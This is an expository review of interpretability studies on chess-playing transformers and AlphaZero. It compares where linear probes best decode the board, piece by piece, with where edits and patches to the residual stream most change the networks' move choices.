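# Board, skill and look-ahead representations across the layers of chess-playing networks

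## Chess networks and the tests used on their layers

A chess-playing neural network takes in a description of a game and returns a score for each possible next move. Many recent ones are transformers, the type of model also used in chatbots. A transformer is a stack of similar layers, each of which refines the numbers from the layer before. Chess networks suit interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, because the facts of a chess game are recorded exactly. For any point in a game, a researcher can look up which piece stands on which square and the players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. A chess engine, a program that calculates good moves, can supply the best continuation.

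A fact such as "White has a pawn on c2" is decodable at a layer if a researcher can predict it from the network's activations, its internal numbers, at that layer. It is causally used there if changing those activations changes the network's output in the expected way. Neither property guarantees the other, and the two can peak at different layers. Research on these properties in chess networks followed earlier work on Othello, a simpler board game, in which researchers decoded the board from the activations of networks trained on lists of moves and then edited the networks' representation of it.

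### Transcript models and square-token networks

Transcript models receive only a list of moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two of them, known as Chess-GPT, with 8 and 16 layers. They learned from 16 million human games from the website Lichess, written in ordinary chess notation (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and so on), and their only task was to predict the next character. The text never lists the positions of the pieces. For example, "Nf3" gives the square a knight moved to but not the square it left.

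Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer model on a notation that gives even less information. Each move is a starting square followed by a landing square, so a knight's move from b1 to c3 becomes two tokens (units of input), b1 and c3, which don't identify the piece as a knight. Both teams' models still choose legal moves more than 99% of the time. Memorization doesn't explain this well, because when Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 games against the training data, none of them matched by the tenth turn. The models more probably reconstruct the board from the moves, which raises the question of which layer they do it in.

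Square-token networks receive the board as 64 tokens, one for each square. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied only the policy network, which has 15 layers and scores moves in a single pass. The input marks which of twelve kinds of piece, if any, occupies each square. A move's score depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square).

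Maia-3 has a similar design but a different purpose, which is to predict what a human of a given strength would play. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe its input as 352 numbers per square. Of these, 96 encode the piece on that square now and in the seven preceding positions, and the other 256 encode the ratings of the two players. A rating k enters as a blend of two learned vectors,

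e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000,

so that a player rated 1500 gets 70% of the weak vector and 30% of the strong one. The version with 23 million parameters has 8 layers and an internal width of 512, according to *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), which builds on it.

Leela and Maia-3 receive the current board as input, so there is no need to ask where they compute it. For this reason, Jenner and colleagues treat board tracking as a separate subject and ask instead where Leela represents moves that neither side has made yet. Maia-3 also receives the players' ratings, while Chess-GPT and Leela do not. Chess-GPT can only infer a player's strength from the moves.

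A transcript model has to represent all 64 squares in the activations at a single point in the text, whereas a square-token network has separate activations for each square. In a square-token network, an experimenter can therefore alter the activations for h4 and leave those for the other 63 squares alone.

### The residual stream and the linear probe

Every test described here acts on the residual stream, the running vector at each token or square that every layer reads from and adds to. In Chess-GPT, this vector has 512 entries. In the simplest case, a layer takes in a vector x, computes f(x), and outputs x + f(x). Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, what one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels or obscures it. Leela differs slightly because it rescales the stream itself after each addition.

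A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train, after the network's own training is over, to predict a fact from activations. For each layer and each of the 64 squares Karvonen fitted

P = softmax(A · W),

where A is the residual stream after that layer, W is a table of 512 by 13 learned weights, and softmax turns the 13 resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. The 13 classes are the six kinds of piece in each color, plus "empty". The probe trains on one set of games and Karvonen scores it on another. Because at least half of the squares on a chessboard are always empty, a probe can score well while detecting very little, so a fair test needs a baseline, such as the same probe fitted to a network with random weights.

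The probes are kept linear because the position on the board is not a linear function of the list of moves. A linear probe has too little capacity to compute the position from the moves, so if it succeeds, the network has already computed the position.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form. It does not show that the network uses the information, although *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that this is a common belief about linear probes. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested language networks with artificial datasets. In one dataset, the property of interest was random noise that did not help with the task, but probes still recovered it well above chance. Activations can also hold what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, calls "leftover" information from earlier processing, which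 no later computation uses.

### Concept probes on AlphaZero

Layer-by-layer probing in chess goes back to McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, built by DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its network is a stack of 20 convolutional blocks, which combine each square with its neighbors, rather than a transformer. Like Leela, it receives the board directly. McGrath and colleagues fitted linear probes for human chess concepts to every block, in many copies of the network saved during a million-step training run. Some concepts, such as material, mobility and king safety, came from the evaluation function of the engine Stockfish 8. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as the presence of a fork or a pin.

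The input to a chess network already describes the position completely, so the network can only lose or rearrange that information. When probe accuracy rises from one block to the next, the later block has therefore put the concept into a form that a simple probe can read. McGrath and colleagues found such rises for many concepts. Whether the opponent threatens checkmate became easier to predict all the way through the network, which they took as a sign that it looks at least one move ahead. After 10 blocks, the probe for Stockfish's overall score explained more than 75% of its variance.

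Other concepts, including threats and material imbalance, peaked at an early block and then dropped steeply. McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations, that later blocks use the information and discard it, or that they re-encode it in a form a linear probe misses. Probing cannot distinguish between these, and McGrath and colleagues state that their probing measures correlation, not causation. They also explain that intervening would be hard because chess concepts depend on one another. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Altering the activations directly avoids this problem but may push the network into a state unlike any it normally enters, after which the later layers may compute meaningless results.

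### Edits, patches and the logit lens

The later work on transcript models took that risk. An edit adds a vector to the residual stream,

x′ = x + αv,

where v is a direction that stands for some fact and α sets the strength. For a board edit, v comes from the weights of a probe. To remove a pawn from c2, Karvonen subtracts the "my pawn" direction of the c2 probe, leaves the text of the game as it was, and lets the model choose a move. If the edit has worked, the move is legal on a board without that pawn. Davis and colleagues use a finer score, the legal move probability mass, which is the share of the model's output probability on tokens that are legal for a stated board. The same formula serves for player skill, with v as a skill vector, a direction that separates strong players' games from weak players' games.

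A successful edit shows that later computation uses the direction v. A failed edit is harder to interpret. It may have the wrong strength, since Davis and colleagues found that weak edits left the output almost unchanged and very strong ones produced gibberish. It may also come too early, so that later layers recompute the fact from the unedited moves and overwrite the change. Any large enough disturbance will alter the output, so Davis and colleagues also added random vectors of the same length as a comparison.

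Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of the network with its value from another, so it does not require choosing a direction. Jenner and colleagues start from a "clean" board and make a "corrupted" copy with a small change, such as one added or missing piece. They run Leela on both boards. During the clean run, they replace the activation at one square, after one layer, with its value from the corrupted run, then let the remaining layers finish. They measure the effect as the log-odds reduction, which is the fall in log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that Leela gives to the correct move. A reduction of 2 lowers that probability from 50% to about 12%.

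If the score collapses, the patched activation held something the network needed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of the swap matters. Putting corrupted values into a clean run, as Jenner and colleagues do, tests whether an activation is necessary. Putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the original behavior. An activation can be sufficient without being necessary when the network keeps duplicates, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) compares to an OR gate. Suppose the activations at two squares both encode the fact that a rook is undefended. Corrupting either one alone changes nothing, even if the network depends entirely on that fact, because it can still use the other. So a patch with no effect is weak evidence that the information goes unused.

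Patching is also less precise than an edit in showing which information matters, because it replaces the whole vector at a square, including everything in it that differs between the two boards. Near the end of the network, patching the target square of the correct move is bound to have an effect, because the move's score is computed directly from that square's vector.

Another tool, the logit lens, passes an intermediate layer's activations through the output head, as if the network ended at that layer, to see which move they would produce. *Decoding Chess Mastery* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2024) applies it to an older 12-layer transcript model. In one example, the model has to choose a destination for the bishop on c1. The lens shows mainly c1 itself after layer 1, and the eventual choice, e3, is visible from layer 2. The lens is harder to apply to Leela because Leela rescales the stream,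 but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) extends it to that design. The lens needs no training, but it detects only what lies in the directions that the output head reads, as Litman (2026) points out in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*. It may therefore miss a great deal of what a layer holds about a move.

### The gap between reading and use

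The gap is the distance in layers between the point where information is best decoded and the point where changing it has the most effect. An invented example shows how a gap can arise. A transcript model has six layers, and in the position it is given, a black rook on e8 prevents White's king on d1 from moving onto the open e-file. Layers 2 and 3 write "black rook on e8" into the residual stream. Layer 4 reads this information and lowers the scores of king moves to the e-file. Layers 5 and 6 select among the remaining moves without using the rook information again, though layer 5 happens to remove some noise from the signal. After each layer, the experimenter probes for the rook information and, in a separate test, tries to delete it.

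| After layer | Probe accuracy | Deletions that make the king moves available again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 5% |
| 2 | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | 96% | 90% |
| 4 | 96% | 0% |
| 5 | 98% | 0% |
| 6 | 97% | 0% |

The probe works best after layer 5, while deleting the rook works best after layer 3. The rook remains in the stream, so it can be read through the last layer, but it no longer affects the move after layer 4. Deleting it after layer 2 only partly works because layer 3 writes it again.

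Some gap between the best layer for probing and the best layer for editing is expected in almost any network, because an edit needs later layers to carry its effect to the output, while a probe needs only the layers before it. A probe's curve is also often flat near its peak, as it is here, so a difference of one percentage point can move the "best" layer by two or three layers. A gap therefore means more when the whole curves differ than when only their peaks do.

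### How the sources number layers

Papers do not agree on where to start counting, and a gap of one or two layers is small enough for this to matter.

| Network | Layers | Numbering in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Chess-GPT (Karvonen) | 8 or 16 | inconsistent |
| Transcript GPT (Davis and colleagues) | 12 | "Embed" for the input, then 1–12 |
| Leela (Jenner and colleagues) | 15 | from 1, by the paper's wording |
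| Maia-3, 23 million parameters (Litman) | 8 | 0–7 |
| AlphaZero (McGrath and colleagues) | 20 blocks | 0 for the input, then 1–20 |

"Layer 5" is the fifth layer in Davis and colleagues' model and the sixth in Litman's account of Maia-3. Each layer in Maia-3 consists of an attention step followed by a second processing step, and Litman also measures between the two. With the input and the final output, this gives 18 readout points for 8 layers.

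Karvonen numbers the layers of Chess-GPT inconsistently. His table of single-layer edits on the 8-layer model has columns headed 1 to 8, but the caption attributes the fifth column's score to "layer 4". The layer ranges in his settings for that model stop at 7, which fits a count from 0. It is unclear whether he counts from 0 or 1 when he reports the layer with the best probe accuracy, so any gap calculated from his figures could be off by one layer.

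## Layers where the board can be read from a chess language model

In the models that Karvonen and Davis and colleagues trained on game transcripts, linear probes recover the board most accurately from layers between the middle of the network and about three-quarters of the way through. At the best layers, the probes label more than 99% of squares correctly in Chess-GPT and about 95% in the 12-layer model.

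### The 8-layer and 16-layer models

At every layer, Karvonen trained one set of 64 square probes on the points in a game where White is to move and another on the points where Black is to move. He did this because Othello networks had turned out to represent a piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. If Chess-GPT does the same, the direction that represents a white pawn on c2 during White's turn represents a black pawn on c2 during Black's turn, and a single linear probe trained on both turns would have to give that direction two contradictory labels.

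Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games that the networks had not seen and tested them on another 10,000. The best probe labeled 99.1% of squares correctly in the 8-layer model and 99.6% in the 16-layer model. The same kind of probe, fitted to networks with random weights, reached 75.0% and 74.7%.

Those baselines are high largely because of empty squares. Karvonen reports an F1 score for each kind of piece and for empty squares. The score combines the share of actual cases that the probe finds with the share of its reports that are correct (1 is perfect). On the untrained networks, the probes score about 0.82 for empty squares but only 0.47 to 0.68 for pieces. On the trained networks, every kind of piece scores above 0.97. Training therefore improves the reading of pieces by more than the rise from 75% to 99% suggests.

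In the 8-layer model, every kind of piece is slightly easier to read when it belongs to the player about to move. For example, the score is 0.998 for that player's king and 0.985 for the opponent's. The 16-layer model has the same pattern for everything except pawns. A plausible reason is that the next move must use one of the mover's own pieces, so a mistake about those pieces raises the training loss more.

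Accuracy peaks at layer 6 in the 8-layer model. The 16-layer model does not reach a similar accuracy until layer 12.

### Why the deeper model finishes no sooner

The 16-layer network takes twice as many layers to work out the board as the 8-layer network, which takes six. Its board is more accurate in the end, with 0.4% of squares wrong rather than 0.9%. Karvonen points out that one might expect a network to work out the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. The 16-layer network has room to do this, since it could do the same computation as the 8-layer network in its first six layers and have ten left.

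The training score depends only on the predicted character, so the network gains nothing by completing the board early. A board completed at layer 12 is as useful as one completed at layer 6, provided that the last four layers are enough to choose a move. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so a deeper network can also divide the same work into smaller steps.

In ordinary language models, layers at the same relative depth appear to do similar computation. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, fitted linear maps from each layer of one Qwen model to each layer of a deeper, independently trained one, and measured how well the shallower model's activations predicted the deeper model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as those one-third of the way through each model. They conclude that the deeper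 model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers.

Chess-GPT fits this pattern, since layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16 are both three-quarters of the way through. If Karvonen counts layers from 0, these are the seventh layer of 8 and the thirteenth of 16, and the match is looser but still close. But the comparison includes only two chess networks, and the deeper one makes fewer than half as many errors, so some of its extra layers probably do more than repeat the same work in smaller steps. Fitting the same linear maps between the two chess networks would test the idea directly.

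In some chess models, the board can be read best before the three-quarters point. The peak is somewhat earlier in the 12-layer model of Davis and colleagues, and much earlier in *ChessGPT* (Gillin, 2026), a small independent project. Gillin trained a 12-layer model on only about 40,000 games and got the best board readings around layer 4, followed by a slow decline. The small training set may explain the difference, as may Gillin's use of one probe for both players' turns. If the later layers increasingly mark pieces as "mine" or "theirs", such a probe would lose accuracy there even if the network lost no information.

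### The 12-layer sweep

Davis and colleagues started with the embedding, the input to the first layer, which combines a vector for the current token with a vector for its position in the sequence. A probe on the embedding labels 78% of squares correctly. Accuracy rises to 82% after layer 1, 85% after layer 2 and 90% after layer 3, which brings the largest single gain. It reaches 92% after layer 4 and 93% after layer 5, stays at 95% from layer 6 to layer 8, and ends between 93% and 94% over the last four layers.

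The embedding baseline contains no trace of the earlier moves, whereas Karvonen's untrained network still mixes earlier tokens into the current one, though randomly. A probe on the embedding can use only the latest square named and how far the game has gone. From these it can learn, for example, that the kings have probably castled by a certain point. The two baselines are still close, at 78% and 75%, which suggests that about three-quarters of squares can be guessed from what boards usually look like.

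From that baseline, the share of wrong squares falls from 22% to 5% over the first eight layers. The peak is low and broad, with every layer from the fifth to the twelfth within two percentage points of the best. Davis and colleagues place it at layers 7 and 8 because the F1 score is slightly higher there than at layer 6. An earlier abstract, *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2025), also gives layers 7 and 8, but it adds little independent support because it describes the same kind of model and probe data. Probes that used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into separate features, did worse and peaked later, with 88% at layer 10.

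The fall after layer 8 is small. As with the concepts that faded in AlphaZero, the later layers may have discarded part of the board or re-encoded it.

### Why the figures are lower than Chess-GPT's

The notation and the training of the probes are more likely explanations for the difference between 95% and 99% than a weaker network. Davis and colleagues' model chooses legal moves 99.9% of the time, slightly more often than either version of Chess-GPT.

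Karvonen's notation names the piece that moves, while Davis and colleagues' model has to infer it from the earlier moves. Karvonen's notation also uses more tokens per move. His training set has 6.5 billion characters for 16 million games averaging about 70 moves, or nearly six characters per move, while Davis and colleagues' model gets two tokens for most moves. Every token passes through all the layers, so Chess-GPT has about three times as many opportunities to update its record of the board during the same game.

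The probes were also trained on different positions. Davis and colleagues took activations from the last five tokens of each game to cover every role a token can have: White's starting square, White's landing square, the same two for Black, and the piece a pawn promotes to. They trained a separate probe for each role. All the examples come from the ends of games, when the network has the most moves to track, and some come from the middle of a move, after the starting square but before the landing square.

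Each of these probes was trained on one position from each of 120,000 games. Karvonen's probes were trained on every turn by one player in 10,000 games, or roughly 350,000 positions. The labels, however, probably made little difference. Davis and colleagues labeled pieces as white or black, but a probe that covers only White's landing squares always gets positions from the same player's turn, so "white" and "mine" are equivalent labels. Only the promotion probes mix the two players' turns.

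A third set of models helps separate the effect of notation from that of probe training. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 12-layer networks with the same width and nearly the same notation as Davis and colleagues' model, some of them on Karvonen's Lichess games. They probed only the last layer, and only at tokens that complete a move, using 50,000 games. On the Lichess model, the probe labeled 97.0% of squares correctly, compared with 94% at the last layer of Davis and colleagues' model, so notation alone cannot explain the whole shortfall. The choice of probe positions probably accounts for part of it, although the two networks also had different training data.

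Balogh and Jelasity's figure is still below Karvonen's. They used a single probe for both players' turns and applied it to the last layer, which is probably not the best one. They also trained a version of the network together with its probe, rewarding a readable board as well as correct predictions. In that version the probe's accuracy rounds to 100.00%. A 12-layer network reading this notation can therefore keep an almost exact board in linear form at its last layer, but ordinary training does not lead it to do so. The more readable board did not increase the share of legal moves, which was 99.85% for the ordinary network and 99.83% for the jointly trained one.

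### From single squares to whole boards

A figure such as 99.6% sounds close to perfect, but it applies to one square, and a board has 64. At that rate the average board has 64 × 0.004 = 0.256 wrong squares. If errors on different squares were independent, the chance of getting a whole board right would be

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77,

so about one board in four would contain a mistake.

The errors are not independent. A probe that misplaces a knight usually gets two squares wrong, the one where it reports the knight and the one where the knight really stands. When errors cluster like this, the same number of wrong squares affects fewer boards. The share of perfect boards must be between 74.4% and 99.6%. It is lowest if each imperfect board has exactly one wrong square, which would make 25.6% of boards imperfect, and highest if every imperfect board is wrong on all 64 squares.

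| Network and layer | Squares correct | Wrong squares per board | Perfect boards if errors were independent | Lowest possible share of perfect boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess-GPT, 16 layers, best layer | 99.6% | 0.26 | 77% | 74% |
| Chess-GPT, 8 layers, best layer | 99.1% | 0.58 | 56% | 42% |
| Balogh and Jelasity, Lichess model, last of 12 layers | 97.0% | 1.9 | 14% | 0% |
| Davis and colleagues, best of 12 layers | 95% | 3.2 | 4% | 0% |

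Assuming independence changes little at the lower end for the 16-layer Chess-GPT. It matters a great deal for the 12-layer models, because 95% accuracy per square could mean that almost no boards are entirely correct or that 95% of them are.

The limited evidence suggests that errors cluster strongly in certain positions. Gillin looked at reconstructions of randomly chosen positions and found that most were perfect. A few had small errors, such as a third knight. Others had errors all over the board, with pieces missing or displaced and white pawns on the first and eighth ranks, where pawns cannot stand. Gillin inspected examples without counting them, and the model had little training, so the proportions may not hold for the larger models. If such widespread failures are common, a two-point gain from one layer to the next might come from a few badly reconstructed boards becoming readable,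 with no change in the rest.

Accuracy averaged over all squares also overstates how well the probes find pieces. Balogh and Jelasity calculated a separate accuracy for squares that hold a piece or where the probe reports one. It is 91.8% on the Lichess model, compared with 97.0% for all squares, and 75% compared with 90% on a model trained on 500,000 high-quality games. The probes are biased towards labelling squares as empty, and they get worse at finding pieces as a game goes on. Overall accuracy stays high because captures leave more empty squares, which are easy to label. Giving piece squares up to 20 times the weight in the probe's training helped only slightly.

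The problem is more severe for binary probes. Gillin also trained probes to predict whether each of the twelve kinds of piece occupies each square. That makes 768 yes-or-no predictions per board, and the correct answer is "yes" for at most 32 of them. A probe that always predicted "no" would be right at least 95.8% of the time, so it is not surprising that the accuracy of these probes varied by only 0.003 between the best and worst layers.

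### Different move orders, same position

Davis and colleagues also ran a test that needs no probe. Different move orders can often lead to the same position. For example, White can move the d-pawn and then the c-pawn, or the c-pawn and then the d-pawn, with Black bringing out a knight in between. If the network's activations depended only on the position, its residual stream would be identical for both orders.

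They took the activations at the last token of 200,000 move sequences, grouped the sequences by the board they led to, and kept the groups with at least ten members. At each layer they then measured the cosine similarity between activations in the same group. This is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They compared the result with the similarity of random pairs, using Cohen's d, a standard measure of the size of a difference:

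d = (mean similarity for the same position − mean similarity for random pairs) / standard deviation for random pairs

| After layer (of 12) | Probe accuracy | Extra similarity for the same position | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 3.6 |
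| 7 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 7.3 |
| 11 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 7.0 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 7.6 |

The difference in similarity is statistically significant at every layer. It only doubles between layers 3 and 8, but Cohen's d becomes about six times as large. This is because d divides the difference by the spread in similarity, and random pairs vary about a third as much at layer 8 as at layer 3.

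Davis and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is path-independent, meaning that it reflects the position and not the route to it. Their results support a weaker claim, that the route matters less in deeper layers. Sequences that lead to the same board usually have the same length and contain mostly the same moves, while random pairs share neither. Some of the similarity in the residual stream may come from this overlap, especially since a position that arises in ten or more different ways is likely to be an early one. A stricter comparison would use pairs of equal length that share all but one of their moves and lead to different boards.

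Complete path independence would not be ideal for predicting human moves. The right to castle depends on whether the king and rook have moved, which is not always clear from the arrangement of pieces, and the order of moves may give clues about the players' skill.

Similarity keeps rising after probe accuracy peaks. From layer 8 to layer 12, the extra similarity grows from 0.58 to 0.70, while probe accuracy slips from 95% to 94%. The two results can diverge because the tests measure different things. A probe needs activations that differ between boards in a way that identifies every piece. The similarity test only needs activations that agree when the board is the same, and they can agree for other reasons. Two move sequences that reach the same position require nearly the same prediction, so their activations should converge as the later layers prepare the output. A last layer that held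 only the scores for the next move would have very high similarity, but a probe could recover little of the board from it.

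## Layers where editing the board changes the model's moves

Probes show where a chess model represents the board, but not where it uses that representation to choose moves. To test this, Karvonen, and Davis and colleagues, deleted pieces from the residual stream and checked whether their models still output moves for those pieces. In the 8-layer Chess-GPT, deleting a piece works best after the fifth layer, one layer before probes read the board best. In the 12-layer model, it works best after layers 3 to 7, while probes work best at layers 7 and 8. In the later layers of both models, probes still read the board well, but deleting a piece has a weaker effect.

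### One edit, step by step

Suppose that Chess-GPT has received the first moves of a game, and that its most probable next move is White's pawn from c2 to c3. Karvonen then tests an edit in four steps:

1. He removes the c2 pawn from a separate copy of the board, which he uses only for scoring.
2. He takes the "my pawn" vector from the probe for c2, multiplies it by a chosen strength and subtracts it from the residual stream. The list of moves that the network receives stays the same.
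3. He samples five moves from the edited network, in proportion to the probabilities it gives them.
4. He counts how many of the five would be legal on the board without the pawn.

Karvonen explains in a blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, that if he deleted a piece at random, most of the network's likely moves would stay legal whether or not the edit had worked. Deleting the piece that the network is about to move makes its most likely move illegal, so the network has to make a different move to pass the test.

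Karvonen's published code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, takes positions from White's first 30 moves in each game. It skips positions where the network would move its king, because a legal game must have a king. It subtracts the vector at every character of the game so far, and repeats this for each new character as the network writes its move.

Karvonen ran the test on 5,000 positions, editing several layers at once.

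| Model | Legal on the original board | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

Without an edit, about 41% of the moves are already legal on the altered board, because the network sometimes chooses to move a different piece. An edit could therefore add at most 59 percentage points. It adds 49 in the 8-layer model, or 84% of what is possible, and 52 in the 16-layer model, or 87%.

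The drop in legality on the original board is a sign that the edit worked. With the c2 pawn gone, a white queen on d3 can move to c2, which is illegal on the original board because White's own pawn is there. In the 8-layer model, at least 8.6% of the moves after an edit are legal on the altered board but not on the original one (90.4% minus 81.8%). A network that only avoided moving the pawn would not make these moves. The edited network sometimes treats the square as empty and moves another piece onto it or through it.

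### Side effects and the strength of an edit

The edit also disturbs the model's representation of other pieces. After Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn, the probes no longer detected it, and the probe readings for White's other pawns also became less distinct.

Some interference of this kind is unavoidable. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares make 768 combinations, or 736 without pawns on the first and last ranks. The residual stream has only 512 dimensions, so at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another. Some of the piece directions must therefore overlap, and subtracting one changes the reading of any that overlap with it.

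The strength of an edit matters in Chess-GPT, as it does in the 12-layer model. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen describes trying a range of strengths on each position and keeping whichever worked best. This raised the share of legal moves to about 98%, which suggests that a badly chosen strength causes most of the remaining failures. The figure is an upper bound, though, because Karvonen picked each strength after seeing the results, and the best of several random samples will look better than a typical one even if all the strengths are equally good.

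He then looked for a rule that would set the strength without knowing the outcome. Let A be the network's activations, P the probe's vector for the piece, V the vector to subtract and t a target for the probe's score. The strength

s = (A · P − t) / (V · P)

makes the probe's score for the piece exactly t after the edit. Karvonen set t to −10, so that the probe would reject the piece about equally firmly in every position. This did 1 to 2 percentage points worse than using the same strength everywhere. Adding the vector for an empty square, on top of subtracting the one for the piece, also lowered the success rate, even though the square is empty on the altered board.

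### The sweep through the 8-layer model

Karvonen also edited one layer at a time. He reports the best result, 85.5%, in the fifth column of his table and attributes it to layer 4 in the caption.

The conflict comes from two ways of numbering the layers. The code in *chess_llm_interpretability* numbers the eight layers from 0 to 7. Its saved board probe for layer 5 has an accuracy of 99.07%, which matches the 99.1% that the paper gives for layer 6. Karvonen's first post on the model, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), likewise reports that the board becomes accurate at layer 5 of the 8-layer network and layer 11 of the 16-layer network, where the paper has 6 and 12. The paper therefore counts from 1 when it reports probe accuracy and in the column headings of the edit table, while "Layer 4" in the caption is left over from the code's numbering and refers to the fifth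 layer. The best edit comes after the fifth layer and the best probe after the sixth.

Readers can also use the code to compare the whole curves. A test file lists the expected probe accuracy at each layer after a short training run on half as many games as in the paper. According to the file, these probes have not finished learning, and the test allows an error of three percentage points.

| Layer (of 8, counted from 1) | Squares read correctly, short training run | Legal moves after editing this layer | Change from 41.0% |
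|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 74.6% | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 76.8% | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 80.3% | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 86.3% | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 98.1% | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 97.8% | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 96.1% | 42.5% | +1.5 |

The success rate is 41% with no edit at all. Editing after the last layer raises it only to 42.5%, while editing after the first layer lowers it to 7.7% and editing after the second lowers it to 23.0%.

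This reading depends on the table counting all five sampled moves, as in the main experiment. The code also records whether the single most probable move after the edit is legal. On that measure the unedited network would score close to zero, because the deletion is chosen to make its most probable move illegal, so 42.5% would be a large effect. Karvonen almost certainly used the five-move measure, because he describes the best single-layer result as within 5% of the multi-layer one, which is true of 85.5% and 90.4%.

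Edits after the first two layers and after the last layer fail for different reasons. After layers 1 and 2, the probe is no more accurate at identifying the board state than a probe on an untrained network, so its "my pawn on c2" vector probably doesn't represent the pawn. Subtracting it damages other information in the network and makes even the moves of other pieces go wrong. After layer 8, only the output head remains, and it can't work out which moves are possible without the pawn. An edit there can only shift the scores of the next characters directly.

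Surprisingly, editing works best after layer 5, where the short-run probes' accuracy has risen only halfway from its layer 1 level to its best. Deleting a piece even succeeds more often after layer 4, where the probes classify 80% of squares correctly, than after layer 7, where they classify 98% correctly. Probe accuracy and editing success peak only one layer apart, but a flat peak can't explain how the two curves differ.

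A likely reason is that the probe's accuracy is an average over all 64 squares, while the edit concerns one piece that the network is about to move. The network may locate that piece earlier than the rest. Longer training would probably also improve the probe at layer 5. In either case, layer 6 does not simply recompute the board from the list of moves and restore the deleted pawn, because then an edit after layer 5 would rarely work.

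Editing several layers works only slightly better than editing the best one. In the 8-layer model, Karvonen's best multi-layer edit covers layers 5 to 8, counted from 1, and gains 4.9 percentage points over editing layer 5 alone. In the 16-layer model, it covers layers 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. He did not publish results for editing each layer of that model separately, so it is unknown whether the best single layer to edit also comes just before layer 12, where the board becomes most readable.

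### Edits in the 12-layer model

Davis and colleagues delete pieces in the same way but measure the total probability the model assigns to legal moves on the altered board. This test is easier than Karvonen's because a next token that is a starting square counts as legal if the piece there has any legal move, whereas Chess-GPT has to complete the move correctly.

They also set the strength by a formula:

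x′ = x + η · ‖LayerNorm(x)‖ · u / ‖u‖

Here x is the residual stream at the edited token, u is the edit vector (the probe's vector for the piece with its sign reversed), and ‖ ‖ means length. Dividing u by its length leaves only its direction. LayerNorm brings the residual stream to a standard scale before it enters a layer, so the edit is η times as long as the layer's normal input. Davis and colleagues chose η = 0.5 after trials on 500 games.

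The best strength also depends on how far the game has gone. Davis and Sukthankar tested values of η from 0 to 2 on the first 25 turns of 500 games, and found that the best value at turn x was close to

0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ,

which falls to about 0.3 by the fifth turn. At that strength, 92% of the probability went to legal tokens on every turn but the first. They suggest that each new token adds proportionally less to the residual stream than the ones before it, so a strong edit later in the game risks overwriting finer information. The value of 0.5 in the larger study is higher than this formula recommends for most of the positions it covers, which may have cost it a few percentage points.

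In that study, Davis and colleagues made 498,058 edits. After an edit, the model put an average of 88.8% of its probability on tokens that were legal on the altered board, compared with 41.0% without an edit. This is 81% of the largest possible improvement, close to Karvonen's 84% and 87%.

### Random vectors and a swapped opening

As a control, Davis and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as the probe edits. The model's first choice stayed the same in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% after a probe edit, so the effect depends on the edit's direction and not just its size.

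The control is lenient, however, because the model's residual stream has 768 entries, and a random vector of that size is nearly at right angles to almost any particular direction the network uses. A harder test would be to subtract the vector for a different piece, such as the h2 pawn when the model would otherwise move the c2 pawn. If the model still moved the c2 pawn, the edit would be specific to one piece rather than disruptive to the whole board.

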